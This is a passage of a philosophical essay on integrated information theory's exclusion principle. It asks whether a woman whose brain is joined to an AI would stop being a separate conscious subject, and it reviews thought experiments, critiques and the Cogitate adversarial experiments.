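Readers of the forum post offered a better reply. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so a very small change can decide whether it fires, and the effects can then spread through the brain. The author partly conceded this. An experience seems to last about a tenth of a second, long enough for a small cause to produce a large physical difference. But a large difference should be visible on a brain scan, and IIT predicts a jump in the number of subjects whether or not such a difference occurs.

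The real difficulty for IIT is explaining why so much should depend on so small a change. When water freezes, an enormous number of molecules start to move differently. When the joined system overtakes Ruth's brain, the only physical change might be one extra fibre, which reverses the order of two nearly equal scores. A defender could compare this to two mountains of almost the same height. If a boulder rolls off one, the other may become the highest in the range. This comparison explains how a sharp line could exist, but not why so much should depend on it. The mountain that becomes the highest is otherwise the same as before, whereas according to IIT, the system with the highest score has experiences and its overlapping rivals have none.

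Tononi and Koch accept this consequence, as their prediction about weakening the corpus callosum shows. They can fairly reply that a strange prediction may still be true. But we have much more reason to believe that small physical differences usually have small mental effects than to believe IIT's exact formula, so the objection should make us less confident that Ruth would vanish at a precise point.

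The objection mostly doesn't apply to the growing route, because adding 1% to the complex usually moves its border by 1%. Experience might change by more than that, since Albantakis and colleagues think a single unit contributes a whole substructure of distinctions and relations rather than one small piece of information. But there is one subject before the step and one after it, so nobody has to explain how ten units could make a subject disappear without a close successor.

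If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, the widening route might not have a sharp threshold either. They imagine two alien brains that each have a million experiences of their own and share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These look like two subjects. Then they imagine two brains that share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot. These look like one slightly disunified subject. If the first pair gradually turned into the second, neither "one" nor "two" would be the right answer at some stage in the middle. Ruth might spend several years at that stage, with no fact about whether she was still a separate subject.

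Nobody can imagine what this would be like, and some people take that as proof that it can't happen. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that it is unfair to demand that we imagine it, because we would have to combine the experiences in one unified act of imagination, and the experiences in the example aren't fully unified.

Their aliens share experiences, which an exclusion principle rules out. Anyone who accepts the example as described must therefore reject exclusion, and with it the main reason to think Ruth's brain can't remain a subject inside the joined system. But a person could accept the small-change objection and keep a version of exclusion that allows vague boundaries. For instance, the largest workspace might always be the subject, even if there was no exact moment when Ruth's workspace and the machine's became one. Absorption would then be gradual but still complete.

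### What Ruth would say at the threshold

If a single fibre did end Ruth as a separate conscious subject, she probably wouldn't mention it. Arguments about replacing neurons help explain why, and why her silence is awkward for integrated information theory (IIT).

Chalmers asks what would happen to the consciousness of a person called Dave if circuits gradually replaced his neurons, each sending exactly the signals that the neuron would have sent. It might disappear suddenly, fade gradually or continue. He thinks a sudden disappearance is the least plausible, since we could divide the crucial replacement into ten smaller ones and ask the question again, until replacing a single tiny component ended Dave's consciousness. The problem with fading is that Dave might at some point see only in black and white while he still described colours and insisted that nothing had changed. He would be conscious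 but badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would most likely continue throughout.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses this kind of story to argue against IIT by making Tononi the patient. Without his knowledge, tiny robots gradually replace his neurons with software on an external computer. The result, "Twin Tononi", behaves exactly as Tononi would have. He defends IIT, says that a computer simulation of a brain can't be conscious, and is certain that he is conscious himself. Then someone shows him a scan of what is in his head. Shanahan thinks Twin Tononi would give up his view about simulations rather than his belief that he is conscious.

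According to IIT, Twin Tononi is wrong and the original Tononi is right. But they make the same claim for the same reasons, and equivalent causal chains produce their words. Neither has measured his own integrated information, and Shanahan argues that the amount plays no causal role in what either says.

The same thing can happen to Ruth without a perfect copy of her neurons. Adding one fibre to her link, like cutting a few from a corpus callosum, would barely change the signals that produce her speech, so her answers just before and just after the threshold would very probably match. Her honesty and attentiveness don't help, because the change in the score sends no signal to her speech areas.

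Ruth's case is less strange than Twin Tononi's in one way. According to IIT, nobody is there when Twin Tononi says he is conscious, whereas "I'm conscious" is true of the larger subject when it comes from Ruth's mouth after the threshold. But the larger subject still gives the reports Ruth would have given, even though its experience may now include everything the machine contributes. If it says it can see only the kitchen, it may be wrong about most of its own experience. Chalmers's complaint about fading therefore applies to absorption as well, except that the subject fails to notice a huge gain instead of a loss.

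Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, makes a related criticism of Tononi's rule. He thinks materialists should accept that beings with broadly similar behaviour, self-reports, abilities and evolutionary history don't differ radically in whether they are conscious. Ruth's brain is almost the same in these respects on both sides of the threshold, yet according to IIT it is a subject on only one side. Supporters of IIT reject the principle because they deny that behaviour settles whether something is conscious. Their position is consistent, but it means that neither they nor Ruth can use her reports to show whether she is still there.

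Shanahan also tries to test how seriously anyone takes what IIT implies about the twin. He imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to undergo torture while software runs his brain. Afterwards, technicians would erase the memory and switch his biological neurons back on. If IIT is right, nobody would feel pain, so the money should be easy to earn. Shanahan doubts that even a poor and devoted supporter of the theory would accept.

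Suppose the engineers instead offer to take Ruth just past the threshold, cause terrible pain, erase the memory and disconnect the machine. According to IIT, a subject will certainly feel that pain, and Ruth has to judge whether that subject will be her. Most people in her position would probably refuse, and not only out of concern for a stranger. This suggests they don't think crossing the threshold would end their existence, but they could be mistaken.

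Shanahan describes a system that could honestly report its own integrated information. It would calculate the amount for any system, including itself, and announce the result. An AI joined to Ruth might in principle do this and tell her, in her own voice, that her brain had stopped being a complex at 4.15 that afternoon. But she would be reading out a calculation, and an engineer with the same data could have told her the same thing.

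The behaviour and reports of early users would be weak evidence about whether they had been absorbed, because we should expect the same behaviour and reports either way. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. The same would probably happen with brains joined to AI. The first users would come home, recognise their families and say that they felt fine, and most people would find this reassuring.

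## How strong the case for exclusion is

Nobody has observed one subject displacing another. Ruth's absorption is a deduction from the exclusion rule, and a neuroscientist could reject that rule while accepting almost everything else in IIT. The theory's proponents think this would be a mistake, because they believe the rule follows from something anyone can find in their own experience.

### Where the rule comes from

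IIT treats it as an axiom that every possible experience has a definite border. To show this, Tononi and colleagues gave the example in 2016, in a passage that Blackmon quotes, of a man at a piano who sees his hands and some books, one of them blue. He isn't having a second experience of the same scene in black and white, or a larger one that also includes the feeling of his blood pressure.

If the man's experience has a definite border, its physical basis in his brain should have one too, including certain neurons and no others. But countless sets of neurons in his brain have some integrated information, so the theory needs a way to select one. It uses the principle that what exists is what exists the most, which makes the system with the highest φs the best candidate for what really exists.

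Tononi and Koch also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit more things than we need. Once we have the winning system, they argue, the many systems that overlap with it "would make no further difference", so we should leave them out.

Exclusion also helps explain sleep. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, points out that a brain in deep sleep still has some integrated information, and IIT sets no minimum amount for consciousness. With exclusion, IIT's supporters can say that the sleeping brain as a whole is not a subject because something overlapping it has more integrated information. Without exclusion, they might have to say that sleepers have dim experiences and forget them, which Mørch considers coherent but somewhat ad hoc. This counts in favour of exclusion, but it should persuade only people who already accept the rest of the theory, and setting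 a minimum amount would explain sleep equally well.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which set out IIT 3.0 in 2014, counts the theory's axioms, including exclusion, among the only truths that nobody can doubt. A year later, Tononi and Koch called them assumptions and said that whether all five were valid was still an open question. The second description seems more accurate. For instance, someone who glances at a speckled hen doesn't seem to experience any definite number of specks. Mørch suggests that a defender of IIT could reply that the person definitely has an experience of an indefinite number.

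In *The Problem with Phi* (2015), Cerullo accepts that we have one experience at a time but objects that IIT extends this to a claim about which systems can be conscious. He considers that claim untestable because nobody could tell from the inside whether they were part of another conscious entity. In a 2018 critique of the theory's axioms, the philosopher Tim Bayne also doubts that they are all self-evident.

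The piano example supports Cerullo. The man can tell us that he isn't having a black-and-white experience, but he can't rule out that another subject in some part of his visual cortex is having one, because he wouldn't feel it. Blackmon calls the inference that there is no such subject an argument from ignorance, and notes that if a brain contained many subjects, each would look inward and report that it was the only one.

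### A border inside a border

Even if every conscious system must have a definite border, a whole and one of its parts could each have one, just as a house and its kitchen each have definite walls. Chalmers made an equivalent objection to IIT in 2015, and Mørch develops it. The exclusion axiom rules out a subject with a vague border or several alternative borders, but it doesn't rule out a second subject with its own border.

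IIT also lets each mechanism within a system contribute only one cause and one effect to an experience. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, a 2019 paper on the theory, argues that this limit may not follow from the exclusiveness of experience either.

So in Ruth's case, we can draw one exact line around her brain and another around the brain and machine together. IIT has to rely on its other two arguments to support the conclusion that only one of these lines is the border of a subject.

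The principle about what exists the most gives little support for exclusion. Even if existence comes in degrees, and a system with a φs of 10.1 exists more than one with a φs of 10, the second system still seems to exist quite a lot. It would take a further premise to conclude that it doesn't exist as a subject at all. A defender might say that we mustn't count the causal power of the same neurons twice. But IIT already allows something similar inside a complex, where one neuron can contribute to many overlapping distinctions, each with its own cause and effect. Defenders would need to explain why subjects should be different.

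The argument from Occam's razor has a similar weakness. Mørch replies that parts aren't extra things in the relevant sense, because anyone who believes in a whole is already committed to its parts. Blackmon compares this to a cake, which doesn't get smaller if we refuse to acknowledge its two halves. He also doubts that exclusion is economical, because it limits the number of subjects but requires two kinds of physically identical system, one conscious and one not. Physicists attribute mass and temperature to both a body and its parts, without supposing that only one of them can have these properties.

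A defender of exclusion can fairly answer that a temperature has no point of view, so consciousness might follow stricter rules. But the claim that additional subjects would make no difference is hard to accept, because if Ruth has a toothache inside the joined system, it makes a difference to her.

Another argument against overlap, which Mørch summarises from Pierfrancesco Basile, starts from the idea that surroundings change how each part of an experience feels. Coffee in Naples, for example, doesn't taste quite like coffee in Edinburgh. If a taste is nothing more than how it feels, the taste of coffee in a larger experience and the taste of coffee in a smaller one must be two different tastes, so two subjects can't share a single taste. Critics doubt that context always matters this much. Basile's argument also has the same gap as the one Mørch builds on Miller's, because it rules out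 shared experiences but not shared neurons.

Intuition might also seem to support exclusion. Experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people strongly resist attributing feelings to a group made up of people. That is some evidence about what we find natural to believe, but it concerns companies and crowds, and it tends to favour the parts over the whole as conscious subjects. People who share the intuition should therefore expect Ruth to remain conscious.

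### Losing consciousness without changing

Suppose Ruth's joined system scores higher than her brain, so that according to IIT it has absorbed her. Naomi's brain is an exact copy of Ruth's, with electrodes in the same places, but her electrodes are connected to a device that plays back a recording. The recording happens to deliver the same pulses that Ruth's AI sends to Ruth, at the same moments. Signals also leave Naomi's brain, but nothing receives them. Every neuron in Naomi's brain does what the matching neuron does in Ruth's.

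A one-way link can't join Naomi to anything, so IIT implies that she is a subject in her own right. It implies that Ruth is not, although their brains are identical and are doing the same thing. The case adapts an argument by Blackmon, who concludes that, if exclusion is true, neuroscientists could turn someone into a zombie just by connecting her brain to the right system and making sure that her brain carried on exactly as before.

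"Zombie" slightly overstates it, because Ruth's neurons would still contribute to the larger system's experience. But her case shows how the rule conflicts with our normal view that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that it depends on what a thing is like and not on what is around it. Mørch contrasts a person's height with being the tallest person in the room, which can change when someone else walks in. Having the highest φs also depends on what else is around, and it is odd to think that having a toothache does too.

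The change could also happen far from Ruth. The weakest link in the joined system might be deep inside the machine, keeping the system's score just below her brain's. If an engineer strengthened that link, the joined system would score highest and Ruth would no longer be a separate subject, even though no signal had yet reached her and every neuron in her head was in the same state as a moment before.

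Mørch's own example is a grid of connected brains. Each new brain raises the grid's score slightly, until one, perhaps the trillionth, makes all the others lose their separate consciousness at once, even those at the far end. Tononi replied that noise in the connections would eventually stop the score from rising. The 2025 revision of φs strengthens his reply, since a noiseless grid would now score zero. But that reply doesn't cover the case of Ruth and Naomi, which doesn't involve a grid.

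A defender of IIT might say that the two women differ in what their neurons *could* do. Had one of Ruth's neurons stayed silent, the AI would have responded differently and affected other neurons, whereas Naomi's recording would have played on unchanged. IIT is a theory about causal powers, so it ought to treat the cases differently. This is a good reason to think that Ruth's joined system might be conscious and that Naomi and her recording do not form a larger subject. But the difference lies in the machines, so it gives no reason to think that anything is missing from Ruth's brain.

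Mørch argues that nearly every theory of consciousness has to give up one of these claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- More basic properties, such as the physical properties of neurons, make up consciousness.

Global workspace theory faces the same choice as IIT. If every workspace is conscious, subjects overlap, and if only the largest is, whether a workspace is conscious depends on whether a larger one surrounds it. Counting only the smallest workspace as conscious would avoid both problems, but then it is hard to see how a child's consciousness could grow as her brain does. So IIT is not alone in this difficulty, and its supporters can give up the claim that consciousness doesn't depend on a system's surroundings. The axiom that experience exists "intrinsically" needn't stop them, because in IIT this means that an experience exists for itself, and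 it could do that while still depending on its surroundings.

Mørch prefers to give up the third claim by combining IIT with the fusion view. Joining the machine would then change the inner nature of Ruth's neurons, although no physical instrument could detect the change. Ruth and Naomi would no longer be complete duplicates. This rescues the intuition, since consciousness can be intrinsic even if outside events start or stop it. Blackmon would reply that two *physically* identical brains still differ in consciousness because of their surroundings.

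The fusion reply works logically, but it requires a new law of nature with no visible physical effect. Mørch recognises that this law might have to act at a distance, as when one more brain joins the far end of a grid. Someone who already believes that matter has an inner, experiential side may accept such a law, but for anyone else, allowing overlap looks like the smaller assumption.

Mørch and Blackmon both acknowledge that even dropping exclusion wouldn't make consciousness fully intrinsic in IIT. The φs of Ruth's brain would still depend partly on the state of the background, including the machine. Blackmon compares φs to weight, which varies with gravity, and suggests looking for the equivalent of mass, a property of the brain that stays the same whatever surrounds it, but nobody has found one.

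### People who carry on as before

Schwitzgebel argues that exclusion would make consciousness almost irrelevant to behaviour. If people joined a group that was more integrated than any of them, each would stop being conscious, yet they might keep working, arguing and describing their feelings as before.

Cerullo retells a smaller example of Schwitzgebel's, in which a tiny organism becomes part of someone's brain and the person immediately loses consciousness because brain and organism together form a larger conscious entity. This isn't a very strong objection to the present version of IIT, because size doesn't decide which system is conscious. If the brain with the organism scores highest, the person's complex has gained one small unit, which is no worse than a month on the growing route. If the organism alone scores highest, the rest of her brain can still form a complex without it. She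 might not notice the change, and on any sensible view of survival it would hardly matter.

The group case is harder to dismiss, because each person would be a small part of something quite unlike her. According to Blackmon, John Horgan made a similar point in 2015 about people who interacted closely enough to form a system with a higher score. IIT's supporters answer that a town or a country should score far lower than its residents, because people communicate by speech, text and gesture, which are slow and narrow compared with the connections inside a brain. But Ruth's engineers are trying to connect her to the AI without those limits, and if they succeeded, this answer would not apply to her.

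Supporters also have an answer in principle, since they deny that behaviour settles whether a system is conscious. On their view, the group's members still act because of an experience, but the experience belongs to the group. Whether this answer satisfies someone depends on why they wanted consciousness to matter, because it gives experience a role but gives none to the experience being Ruth's own.

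Blackmon points out that if IIT is true and you know that you are conscious, you can infer, without investigating anything else, that no larger system in the universe that contains your conscious brain region has a higher score. Ruth could apparently reason the same way and conclude from being conscious that she hasn't been absorbed. But her brain would go through the same reasoning after absorption, and the words would then express a thought of the larger subject. That subject would be right that nothing larger had absorbed *it*, but anyone listening would mistake this for evidence that Ruth hadn't been absorbed.

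### What experiments have tested

IIT's experimental record might justify believing in exclusion even if the philosophical arguments for it are weak. People sometimes accept a theory's strange consequences because the theory has passed difficult tests.

The Cogitate Consortium ran the most ambitious test so far, bringing together supporters of IIT, supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and researchers committed to neither. Global neuronal workspace theory is a version of workspace theory that gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The two sides agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

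The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Most were in brain scanners, and 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Participants watched for a few particular targets, so the researchers could also examine how the brain responded to pictures irrelevant to the task.

| Measurement | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
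|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone sees | Best at the back of the cortex, and adding the front doesn't help | The front also carries the information | Both areas revealed the type of picture, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned. Adding the front didn't help |
| Activity while a picture stays on the screen | Continues at the back for as long as the picture | Brief bursts at the front when the picture appears and disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active. The front responded when pictures appeared, but not as predicted when they disappeared |
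| Coordination between areas | Lasting, within the back | Brief, between the front and the back | No lasting coordination at the back. Brief coordination with the front appeared only in exploratory analyses |

The results challenged both theories. The missing coordination was the most direct problem for IIT, which holds that the connections among neurons at the back of the cortex help to specify what we experience. Its supporters can point out that few of the patients had electrodes in the earliest visual areas. One of the main analyses included 12 electrodes there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Another problem is harder to attribute to the equipment. Information about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second, although participants could presumably still see its direction.

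IIT's successes are also less distinctive than they look because, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, other theories share its prediction about the back of the cortex. They acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that a theory's supporters could respond to a bad result by proposing a different biological basis while keeping the mathematics. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, concludes that the deeper problem is with what researchers can measure.

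Cerullo had raised a similar problem about older evidence. IIT's supporters say the theory explains why losing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness and why split-brain surgery may divide it. Cerullo invented a parody theory, on which consciousness is simply information travelling in loops, and showed that it makes the same predictions.

Two more collaborations are under way. One, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories on which the brain constantly predicts its own input (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*). One of its questions is whether inactive neurons contribute to experience (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2025, *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness (INTREPID)*). IIT implies that they can. A positive result would be remarkable and would make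 the rest of IIT considerably more believable. The other project will compare IIT and workspace theory in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out its methods. Neither project appears to have published its main results yet.

None of these experiments tests exclusion directly. Nobody in the Cogitate study calculated φs for a participant's brain, let alone for two overlapping parts of it. If each participant had a second, smaller subject inside the region that IIT identifies as the basis of their experience, the electrodes would have picked up the same signals and the participants would have pressed the same buttons. A version of IIT without exclusion could have made the same three predictions about the larger subject. Even a positive result from silent neurons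 would show only that those neurons mattered to some experience. It would not rule out other experiences that overlapped with it.

### The pseudoscience dispute

After early results from the Cogitate study came out in 2023, more than 100 academics signed an online letter that September calling IIT pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious, and that the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. They published a longer commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In their reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues wrote that the letter "had much fervor and little fact" and blamed the attack on a crisis in the view that consciousness is a kind of computation.

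"Pseudoscience" is a poor description of the theory, because its supporters agreed in writing how some of its predictions could fail and then helped publish the failure. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) also assessed the charge critically and looked for lessons the field could draw from the dispute. But the critics were right that the experiment did not test the core of the theory, as Ferrante and colleagues largely acknowledge.

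The doubts now extend to IIT's rivals. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes an October 2026 paper in *Neuron* in which the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful.

Some of the strongest objections to IIT are conceptual rather than experimental. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a plain grid of simple logic gates, if large enough, could have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and said that such a grid could be conscious. The gates had no noise, so the 2025 revision would reduce their φs to zero, but the revision wasn't a reply to Aaronson's general complaint that simple, repetitive structures can score too well. Anyone who finds Tononi's answer absurd has a reason to doubt IIT even before considering exclusion, but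 someone who accepts it could still drop exclusion and keep the rest of the theory, as Blackmon recommends.

### If Ruth can exist inside a larger subject

Without exclusion, Ruth is still a subject in the twentieth year, because her brain still meets whatever conditions made it one before the operation. If the joined system also meets them, it is a second subject, and her brain is part of it. The widening link might have changed her experience enormously, but she never vanished because something else scored higher.

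Ruth probably wouldn't notice the other subject. Blackmon suggests that when two subjects overlap, one may receive the results of the other's conscious processing as thoughts that just come to it. The name of a half-forgotten actor might pop into Ruth's head after the larger subject had thought about the question for a while. She would have no reason to suspect that another subject was involved, because names also popped into her head before the operation.

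Ruth could keep her point of view but still lose much of her control if her body's actions came to depend mostly on processes outside her brain. She might want to stop talking and hear herself carry on. Exclusion at least implies that nobody would be trapped in that position, because no separate Ruth would be left.

It is also hard to allow only a little overlap between conscious subjects. If any system with some integrated information is conscious, Ruth's brain already contained an immense number of other subjects before the surgery, and she was part of many larger ones, including a very faintly conscious solar system. A stricter theory, such as one that requires a workspace, would rule out the solar system but not the countless workspaces that differ from hers by a few neurons. Ruth would survive the merger, but as one of many overlapping subjects, and it would be hard to say which of them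 "Ruth" had ever referred to.

Mørch reports an argument by Jonathan Simon that allowing overlapping minds in one brain has absurd moral results. People with more neurons would contain more of these minds, and so would count for more. Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that perhaps only the experiences matter, not how many subjects have them. A toothache shared by a million overlapping subjects would then count as one toothache, and dentists would not need to treat people with more neurons first.

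Roelofs and Sebo's reply depends on Ruth and the joined system *sharing* a single pain, so that there is only one to relieve. If the same neurons instead support two separate pains, one hers and one the larger subject's, the argument gives no reason to count them as one. Nobody can tell these cases apart in a brain, as the evidence from the Hogan twins showed.

If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, there may not be a whole number of subjects. Ruth and the joined system could start with almost no experiences in common and end up sharing nearly all of hers, without any single fibre accounting for the change.

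Whether exclusion is true also affects what switching off the link would do. If it is true, disconnecting the machine after absorption ends the larger subject and makes Ruth's brain a subject again, so engineers could describe it as a rescue. If subjects can overlap, Ruth never stopped being a subject and didn't need rescuing, and disconnecting the machine would end a second conscious subject that had existed alongside her.
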